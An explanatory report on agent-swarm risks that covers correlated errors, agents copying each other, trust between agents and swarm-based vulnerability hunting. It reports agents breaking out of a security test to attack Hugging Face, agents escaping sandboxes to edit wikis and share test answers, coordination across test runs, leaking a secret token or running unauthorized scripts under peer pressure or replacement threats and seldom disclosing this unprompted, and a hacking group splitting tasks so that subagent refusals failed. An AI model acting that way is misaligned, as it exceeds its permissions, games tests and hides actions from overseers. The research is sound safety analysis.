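# Risks of deploying agent swarms: vulnerability discovery, overloaded systems, price collusion and conflicts over permissions

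## What an agent swarm is and how its failures have been studied

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that work at the same time in a shared environment, such as a code repository, a market or a company's servers, and that can affect or communicate with one another as peers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run commands, open web pages or edit files. By the summer of 2026, at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were each running thousands of agents.

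Deploying an agent swarm carries four kinds of risk. Agents that search code together find security flaws that other methods miss, which helps both the code's owner and potential attackers. Agents that depend on the same limited service can overload it with requests. Agents that set prices for rival sellers can settle on a common price instead of competing. Agents with incompatible instructions for the same system can go from disagreeing about the task to disputing who may log in.

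### From a model to a swarm

Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes what text should come next. It works one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Every token takes computing effort, so the token count is a rough measure of how much computing a task takes. A running copy of a model is called an instance. A company that can pay for the computers can start ten thousand instances of one model, all with the same training. The instances differ in their context, which is the text an instance has available at a given moment, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and the record of its work so far.

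An instance by itself only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns it into an agent. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The model writes a command to run the test, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the context. The model then writes a change to the faulty file, the scaffold saves it, and the cycle repeats until the test passes or the agent gives up. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

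An agent often works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and user accounts that runs on a larger physical one. Agents on separate virtual machines cannot overwrite each other's files, and they form a swarm only if they share something else. This may be a forum where they post messages, or a repository, the store of a project's code and its history, to which they submit pull requests (proposed changes that take effect once someone merges them). It may also be something that nobody set up for communication, such as a public price list or a queue for computing jobs. Flooding, collusion and sabotage all happen through shared resources like these.

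In this report, an agent swarm is a group of AI agents in which each one's actions change what the others can do. The agents need not share a goal. For example, they may set prices for competing sellers or have orders to rebuild the same program in different ways. Popular accounts tend to define a swarm by its purpose. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"*, described a group of AIs that work together to accomplish a shared goal, which is too narrow to include either example.

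### Orchestrators and peers

The simplest way to run many agents is to put one of them in charge. Engineers call this agent the orchestrator, or lead agent, and those under it subagents. Anthropic's Research feature worked this way when the company described it in 2025. The lead agent broke a user's question into parts, started a subagent for each part with a written brief, waited for the whole batch to finish and combined their results. The subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked. The lead agent used a subagent much as it would use a search engine, by sending a request and receiving a result.

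Even so, early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague briefs led several subagents to run the same searches. But the result was wasted work, and the obvious place for Anthropic to correct it was in the instructions to the lead agent.

In a swarm of peers, no agent has the authority to settle conflicts between the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat each other as "distinct, long-lived peers" with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Such peers may answer to different people, and one may undo another's work and still be running the next day.

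Swarms can also form without anyone designing them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives an example from August 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that instances of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. They had also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A company with two hundred agents that all write to one repository may therefore be running a swarm, even if it didn't design one. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) made a similar point about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Several instances of Claude Code could edit the same repository and interfere with each other's work, whereas most multi-agent products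 of the time left no side effects on a shared environment.

### Why companies run many agents, and what it costs

Epoch AI gave three reasons for running instances in parallel: it solves harder problems, finishes work sooner, and uses computer memory more efficiently, because no single instance has to hold the record of every subtask. In the best-known result supporting the first reason, Anthropic found that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group split the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

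It is unclear how much of that gain comes from cooperation, because the group also used far more tokens. When Anthropic's engineers analysed scores on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance. A good part of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Epoch AI argued that a single agent could not have made good use of that many tokens, because models handled very long contexts badly, and that several agents with short contexts avoided this problem. That argument was reasonable in August 2025 but is weaker now. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for business customers, notes that newer methods of managing context let a single agent keep its memory over much longer tasks.

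The same guide reports that in Anthropic's tests, multi-agent set-ups typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. The extra tokens are used because several agents hold copies of the same context, exchange messages to coordinate, and write summaries when they hand over work. Older figures from 2025 fit this range. An agent then used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system used nearly 4 times as many as the single agent. However, the guide deals mainly with orchestrators and subagents, and a swarm of peers that negotiate everything among themselves could well fall outside the range.

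Splitting work among agents does not always save time. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025 that running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But according to the later guide, multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they require so much more computation, and their main benefit is thoroughness. The guide also describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then matched the results by writing better instructions for one agent. In one experiment, Anthropic divided software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the subagents used more tokens coordinating than doing the work.

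Companies still run large numbers of agents, and a small case from April 2026 shows why. Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open problem in AI safety research and a shared forum for their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, over 800 cumulative hours and at a cost of roughly $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The comparison is uneven because the agents had many times more working hours, but they cost only about $22 per agent-hour, which gives managers a reason to run more of them.

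The largest documented case is OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published by OpenAI on 8 September, reports that about 10,000 concurrent agents reached a solution some 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did far more work than communication. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). MyJoyOnline noted in September that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, had not publicly accepted it. The size of the swarm does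 not depend on whether the proof is correct, but the evidence for it also comes from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI's system mixed the two designs. Agents could communicate as peers within their group. Above them, staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents between problems, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

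Anthropic runs still more agents in its own operations. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000". Both articles draw on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. Neither article reports how many of these agents could communicate with one another, so the platform might hold a few big swarms, thousands of small ones, or mostly agents that work alone.

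### Anthropic's experiments of August 2026

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, the post already mentioned, is the fullest source on how swarms fail. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous behaviour, published it on 13 August 2026. The experiments use six Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5), though not every model appears in every experiment.

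In two of the experiments, the agents work on a common project. In one, 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and in the other, swarms of 10 to 80 agents have twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In a third experiment, agents manage job queues on a system and compete for its limited bandwidth. A fourth is a pricing game for three to eight sellers. A fifth deliberately creates a conflict by ordering three agents to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages, and the agents do not know about each other at the start. Two further experiments concern trust. In one, a listener must make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. In the other, groups of four agents must choose between two options when the decisive facts are divided among them. Anthropic also reports a few observations on how often agents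 that run on the same model make the same choice.

All the agents ran on Claude, which is the most important limit on the findings. Anthropic acknowledges this and expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different histories and will presumably come from different companies. The experiments therefore apply best to a company that fills a system with copies of one model, which is also the cheapest and simplest approach. They are a poor guide to a market where Claude agents interact with agents from OpenAI or Google.

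The post also leaves out some details of its experiments. Anthropic reports 120 episodes per model for the rewriting conflict and 400 per model for the scattered-facts task, but it gives figures from only one run of the job queues and does not say how many times it ran the pricing game. It compares its agents with people at several points but does not report having people do the same tasks. As of early October 2026, Anthropic appears not to have released a paper, data or code to accompany the research post, so outsiders cannot check how the team scored an episode or rerun it with other models. Many of the results are embarrassing for Anthropic, which counts in the post's favour.

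### Experiments, incidents and field data

Anthropic's tests are staged experiments, in which researchers choose the instructions, tools and shared environment, then watch what happens. The advantage is that they can repeat a run, or change one condition and keep the rest the same. Researchers outside the companies also run staged experiments. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Natalie Shapira, David Bau and colleagues, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, file systems and the ability to run commands.

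A staged experiment can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in real deployments. Suppose 60 of 100 runs of a staged conflict end in sabotage. That 60% rate applies only to agents that researchers deliberately gave contradictory orders. Estimating how many companies will see sabotage also requires knowing how often real agents receive such orders, which this kind of experiment doesn't measure.

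Real incidents are evidence that agents can misbehave even when researchers haven't designed a scenario to make them do so. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had scripted either step. According to CBS News, about 1,200 agents were involved, some 700 of them in the attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The conditions were unusual, however. Anderson points out that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Incidents also reach the public because they are dramatic, so they are a bad sample of how swarms usually behave.

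Estimating how often agents fail requires field data, meaning systematic records of agents in normal use, including uneventful cases. For example, Mint reported that Anthropic's internal monitoring checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, which works out to some 21,000 blocked actions that month. This figure depends on what the monitor was set up to detect, omits whatever it missed, and does not distinguish one agent's mistake from conflict or collusion between agents.

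Testing before release does little to fill the gap. Companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The only multi-agent tests Anderson found in them were Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between simulated businesses, and some basic capability evaluations in the card for Claude Opus 5.

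## Why agents built on the same model make the same choices

System cards mostly describe how one agent behaves. When a company runs a thousand copies of that agent and they all face the same situation, most will probably respond the same way, even if that response is wrong.

At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they compute the same probabilities whenever they have the same context. Their choices can still differ because of the random draw, but not by much if one option has most of the probability. If a model gives a 60% chance to one name for a new file, about six in ten copies will choose that name, however many other names are possible.

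People have favourite names too, but each person's choice reflects a different upbringing, job and set of memories. Anthropic lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another, which are its context, scaffold and model. When a company starts a swarm with a single prompt, all three are nearly the same for every agent.

Anthropic saw the effect several times in its experiments. In an early version of the fantasy-game project, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them decided to create a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop where agents chose their own subjects, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another swarm had instructions to work together while each agent created something impressive. Over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws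 images by simulating rays of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which turns source code, including its own, into runnable programs. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Acting alike did more damage in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of the standard game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Under a common scoring rule, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a given round by defecting, but two players who keep defecting earn a third as much as two who keep cooperating. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a defector can expect retaliation later. Anthropic's agents could also communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and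 defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

Similarity alone can't explain that result, since identical agents could just as well have all cooperated. It does explain why all the agents made the same choice. But without a comparison group, it is unclear how much more alike they were than a group of human programmers or writers would have been.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

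A correlated failure happens when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, a context or instructions. A standard statistical formula gives its effect on a group. Suppose N agents attempt the same task, each errs with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. If r is 0, knowing that one agent erred doesn't help predict whether another did, and if r is 1, they always err together.

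Count an error as 1 and a correct result as 0. Each agent's score then has a variance of p(1 − p), and the covariance between two agents' scores is r times that amount. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which comes to:

Variance of the number of errors = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The average number of errors is Np, whatever the value of r. Correlation only changes how the errors bunch together.

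If 30 agents each have an error rate of 10%, three of them err on average. If their errors are independent, the variance is 30 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so more than six errors would be unusual. With r = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 15.5, the variance rises to about 42 and the standard deviation to 6.5. The swarm will then make no errors on many tasks, but a large part of it will fail on a few.

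Dividing N by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent agents whose error rate would vary just as much:

Effective number of agents = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

For the 30 agents, the effective number is 30/15.5, or about two. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, a swarm of ten thousand agents is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

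Correlated errors make a majority vote less useful. One simple way to get r = 0.5 is to assume that the agents are all right or all wrong together on half of all tasks and err independently on the other half. The majority would then be wrong on about 5% of tasks, which is half the error rate of a single agent, and the vote would cost thirty times as much. If all the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about four tasks in a billion.

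Sharing a model doesn't reduce the amount of work a swarm can do. Thirty agents with different jobs can still finish all thirty. But the company loses the value of a second opinion, and individual mistakes no longer tend to cancel out. This matters even when the agents aren't voting on an answer, for example when every agent responds to a slow system by sending it more requests, or when every seller's agent decides to match the lowest price.

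The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Anthropic has not published an error correlation for its agents, and the branch names and story titles are evidence of shared preferences rather than shared errors. The formula also assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation, but a real swarm may contain several clusters of highly correlated agents.

### Whether a mix of models would help

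Anthropic cautions that agents outside the laboratory will vary more, partly because they will run on different models. Researchers have tested the point about different models and found that even models from different companies share many of their errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the figure. By the formula above, the three models from three companies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier work by Mannes and colleagues, so the two groups may have faced quite different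 questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes almost everyone wrong in the same direction.

Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem because the correct answer is already settled. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because a user can't be sure in advance which of the 15 will be best. Even so, 15 independent voters who were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but when only a minority did, the others usually outvoted them.

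Using better models may not make agents' choices more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when both were accurate overall, or when they shared a developer or a base architecture. A company that picks the three most accurate models on the market may therefore get less variety than it expects.

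The choice of the second model still matters a lot. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them was wrong. For four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Part of the overlap comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are so plausible that many models choose them. Four pairs are too few to rank combinations of models, but the range is wide enough that a company should measure the overlap on its own tasks before relying on a second model as a check.

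Anthropic's caveat is therefore right that a mix of models would help, but it would probably help less than one would hope. Giving agents different contexts could help more, as long as they don't spend their time reading one another's work.

### How agents copy one another

The agents described so far made the same choice because they started out alike, but agents can also become more alike as they work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate failures. In "monoculture collapse", agents on similar models are all vulnerable to the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. Both raise r in the formula.

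A few small German wikis contain an unusually complete record of agents copying one another. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit these wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The agents had to answer a series of timed questions about public statistics, and they used the wikis to share answers with other agents that had the same questions. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent worked for an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards, so one group could pass on what it learned to the next only through the wiki pages.

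In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used the edit logs to reconstruct what each agent could have seen before it wrote. They studied which page an agent chose to write on, what username it took and how it worded its message. In all three cases, the probability of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what was visible. A page with a fifth of the recent edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers. The 1,201 usernames in the main sample contained 4,128 pieces in total but only 256 different ones, such as "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout".

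For wording, De Marzo and colleagues fitted a simple equation. If two forms A and B compete, and A makes up a share ρ of the uses on the page, then the next agent writes A with probability

P(A) = μ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)ρ

Here μ<sub>A</sub> is the chance that an agent writes A when the page contains only B, and μ<sub>B</sub> is the chance that it writes B when the page contains only A. These two numbers measure the model's own habits. If both are 0.05 and A fills 80% of the page, the next agent writes A with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. The habits were strong for choices such as capitalization and weak for labels the agents had invented on the wiki. Agents that saw only "#4" as the label for the fourth question wrote the rival label "R4" 5% of the time.

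Some of the agreement probably arose without copying, because the agents came from one company and had similar instructions. For instance, "OECD" became a popular piece of a username, but it was also the name of a source of test questions. A shared habit would have produced the same wording everywhere, though, and the wiki's pages were each consistent but different from one another. In the 348 cases where the usual form on the page conflicted with the usual form in recent edits, the newcomer followed the page 72% of the time. The logs don't record what an agent read, so De Marzo and colleagues can only show that the visible text predicts what the agent writes.

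The worry for a company is that an outsider could easily steer such agents by writing to a page they consult, without access to the model or its instructions. The first entry on a page strongly influences what follows, and no older agent is around with a record of a different convention. An accidental mistake can spread the same way. If one agent records a wrong answer where the others will look for it, errors that would have been independent become correlated.

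### Which sources agents believe

Copying would do less harm if agents could tell a good source from a bad one. Anthropic's test with a lying scout measured this ability. The listener made 10 to 15 decisions per episode, such as which of two routes to take. The four scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

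As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally scored closer to a listener that knew which scout to ignore. However, the scouts followed a script, and only one lied. A liar that argued back, or two liars with matching stories, would have been harder to catch.

The hidden-profile test posed the opposite problem, because the agents needed to believe information that only one of them had. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about the first candidate, and each also knows one different good thing about the second. Each person alone would favor the first candidate by three to one, but when they pool what they know, the second wins by four to three. Anthropic gave groups of agents choices with this structure about hiring, investments and property, and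 the agents voted after a discussion.

Across 400 episodes per model, a majority of agents in Mythos 5 groups chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so in only 17 to 36% of episodes, below the 50% expected from one coin toss for the whole group, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and to drop an unshared fact once they seem to agree. But people bring different assumptions about which facts matter, while four copies of one model may not.

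Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical would help with the liar but hurt with the lone voice, and that making them more trusting would do the reverse. This trade-off applies to a general instruction to trust more or less, but a model can still do well on both, as Mythos 5 did.

AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, tested how agents respond to pressure from other agents. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, a kind of password. On a forum, 24 other agents had the solution but demanded that newcomers first post the token and run an installation script. In 181 trials, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

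It is hard to tell how much of this difference the swarm caused. Neither TechRadar nor Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports whether agents on the ordinary forum also faced demands for the token and the script. If they did not, the agents in the swarm may have given in because someone asked and offered help in return, and a single persuasive stranger might have been as effective as 24 peers. Threats also had an effect. When the researchers told agents that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents that were not threatened.

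The averages also conceal large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have no complete score because content filters cut their trials short, according to Head Topics. Depending on the model, a company running a hundred agents on it might therefore see no leaks, or far more than the 15 or so expected from the average.

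Agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, 8 told the user unprompted, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that installed the script, 15 told the user unprompted, and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are too large for 181 trials at the reported rates, so they must include other runs. Asking agents directly what they have shared or installed takes little effort and, on this evidence, usually gets them to disclose it.

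### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They are referring to systems in which a single organisation controls every agent, so the problem can arise without outsiders or rival companies.

Anderson's argument is about composition, where a property composes if a group must have it whenever every member has it. Many properties don't compose. For example, ten people may each be light enough for a lift but too heavy for it together. Anderson argues that a group of agents can likewise have dangerous abilities that no member has and lack safeguards that every member has.

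Anderson's clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless, then handed these to separate Claude subagents. A subagent that refused every plainly harmful request would still have done its part, because it never received such a request. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues, which found that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against this method. He also cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who found that agents which individually accept correction from humans can resist it as a group.

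Anderson points out that a swarm could turn harmful even if its model doesn't secretly pursue the same bad goal in every situation, which safety researchers have often worried about. If something in a shared repository or a popular website causes one agent to misbehave, it may do the same to every other agent that reads it. He therefore recommends monitoring a swarm with a different model from the one that runs it, ideally one from a different family. The research on shared errors supports this advice, but also suggests that a monitor from another company will miss some of the same things.

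The argument shows that tests of single agents are not enough, but not that groups usually behave worse than their members. Groups can also do better, for example when one agent catches another's mistake. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. But he also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the risk of bad behaviour spreading from agent to agent is easy to reduce at present.

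It is also hard to tell from the real incidents whether agents corrupt one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the swarm's message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway, and it is not yet clear how many other agents it would have persuaded to join them.

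## Finding vulnerabilities that other methods miss

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something it should not, such as reveal another user's files. Searching for vulnerabilities suits a swarm better than most work does because the agents don't have to wait for each other. One agent can study how a program opens images while another studies how it checks passwords. If one agent overlooks a flaw, that does not stop the others from continuing.

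### The 45-agent experiment

The simplest way to search code with AI agents is to assign each one a single codebase, or a single file within it, and have them work separately. Anthropic scans open-source software this way. In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic compared this method with a swarm of 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine, that could coordinate through a forum. All 45 received the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, so any division of labour had to come from the agents themselves.

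The agents reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent then made the final decision on whether each submission was both valid and new.

Running on Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents on the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens. It found them at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that it was far from finding all the flaws in the 15 projects. The agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually work better than uncoordinated searching.

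The same set-up with Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities. Changing the model made a more than sixfold difference, though the two swarms may have used different numbers of tokens.

All of these totals depend on the arbiter's judgement. Anthropic does not say whether people checked the 266 findings or which model the arbiter ran on. If the arbiter ran on the same model as the finders, it may have accepted some of their mistakes.

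### How much of the gain came from coordination

The Mythos Preview swarm found 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens and the independent agents found 3.2, but the swarm could search anywhere in each project, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories. Roughly half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were outside those directories. If we count only the other half, about 133, the swarm's rate falls to 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic says the two methods then seem comparable.

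The swarm's rate still looks 50% higher, but the counts are too small to support much of a conclusion. The independent agents found 21 core flaws using 6.5 million tokens. At its rate of 4.9 per million tokens, the swarm would have found about 32 with the same number of tokens. However, a search that finds 21 flaws in one run could plausibly have a long-run average between 13 and 32.

The token counts are also hard to compare. The swarm used some of its 27 million tokens on code outside the core, so dividing the core finds by all 27 million understates how efficiently it searched the core. On the other hand, Anthropic's graph counts tokens sampled, which normally means tokens that a model writes. The swarm's agents also had to read the forum, and a company pays for the tokens its agents read too.

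A bigger problem is that the experiment changed two things at once. The swarm's agents could talk to each other and could search anywhere in the code. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have needed a third group of agents that could search anywhere but not communicate. That group might have done badly, since copies of one model with one prompt would probably have searched the same files and reported the same flaws. The forum may have helped mainly by spreading the agents out. If so, a simple program that assigned each agent a different part of the code, including parts outside the core, might have achieved much of the same gain.

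Anthropic also doesn't say how serious the flaws outside the core directories were. A flaw in a rarely used example program usually matters less than one in the code that every user runs. But attackers aren't limited to the core directories, and a company that searches only the code it considers important could easily miss a way in.

Anderson also sees no clear advantage per token in the result, but he expects coordination to matter more in a real attack. An attacker with many agents can take more actions before the defenders respond. One agent can also tell another what kind of flaw to look for, which makes it easier to combine several small flaws into a serious one. Anthropic's experiment counted flaws one at a time, so it did not measure this.

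### Estimating how many flaws both searches missed

Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches. An overlap like this can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws remain, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

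The following is a worked example and not an estimate by Anthropic. Treat the 21 flaws from the independent agents as the marked fish and the swarm's 133 core finds as the second batch:

Estimated flaws in the core code = (21 × 133) / 12 ≈ 233

The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all the flaws in the core code, the total is about 233, since the swarm found 133. Together the two searches found 142 different flaws (21 + 133 − 12), so about 90 would remain.

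The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Neither assumption is realistic here, because some flaws are much easier to spot than others and both groups of agents ran on Mythos Preview. They probably noticed the same easy flaws, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of 233 too low. But if the independent agents had to search parts of the core code that the swarm mostly ignored, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

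The inputs are also rough. The figure of 133 is approximate: it is half of 266, because Anthropic gives the core share as "roughly half". Three more shared finds would lower the estimate to 186, and three fewer would raise it to 310. False findings would distort the estimate further.

Even if none of these assumptions hold, a company that can afford both kinds of search has a good reason to run both. The swarm missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

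### Fuzzing, static analysis and human audit

Anthropic's experiment compared the swarm with a different way of running the same AI model, not with the methods that security teams relied on before AI agents. Those methods include fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program large amounts of malformed input and watches for crashes; static analysis, which examines code without running it and looks for patterns that often indicate a mistake; and human audits, in which an expert reads the code. A good fuzzer might have caught many of the 266 finds or hardly any.

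The evidence on these comparisons is mostly indirect, and it comes from AI agents in general rather than swarms. Much of it consists of old flaws in heavily tested software. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws in open-source software that had long escaped notice. Two months later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its secure design. TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead*, an opinion piece by the chief technology officer of a security vendor, points out that experts had audited and fuzzed OpenBSD countless times.

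Discoveries like these prove that earlier methods missed something, but not that an AI agent finds more than a fuzzer does. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, OSS-Fuzz, has been available since 2016, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. Developers have presumably fixed most of what it found. An AI agent that searches the same code today can't find flaws that have already been fixed, so its results don't show how many of them it would have caught. A fair test would give each method the same budget and the same code, with the same known flaws still in it.

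Firefox offers a better yardstick, because its developer, Mozilla, counts the flaws it fixes from every source. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. But a new method does well on its first pass because it can find flaws that have built up over years, so a better test will be whether Mythos keeps finding hundreds per release.

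Comparisons with human testers are favourable but vague. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Techzine reports that Cloudflare's team told Anthropic the rate of false alarms was better than that of human testers, but the article gives no figure for either. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, whereas the AI reports he saw 18 months earlier were "appalling".

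There is also disagreement about whether Anthropic's model, Mythos, finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, calls this claim simply untrue in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), and complains that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check it. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, noted in June that a finder called AISLE had discovered an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. A company should therefore expect attackers to use other tools to find some of the same flaws as Mythos.

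### Other tests of whether coordination helps

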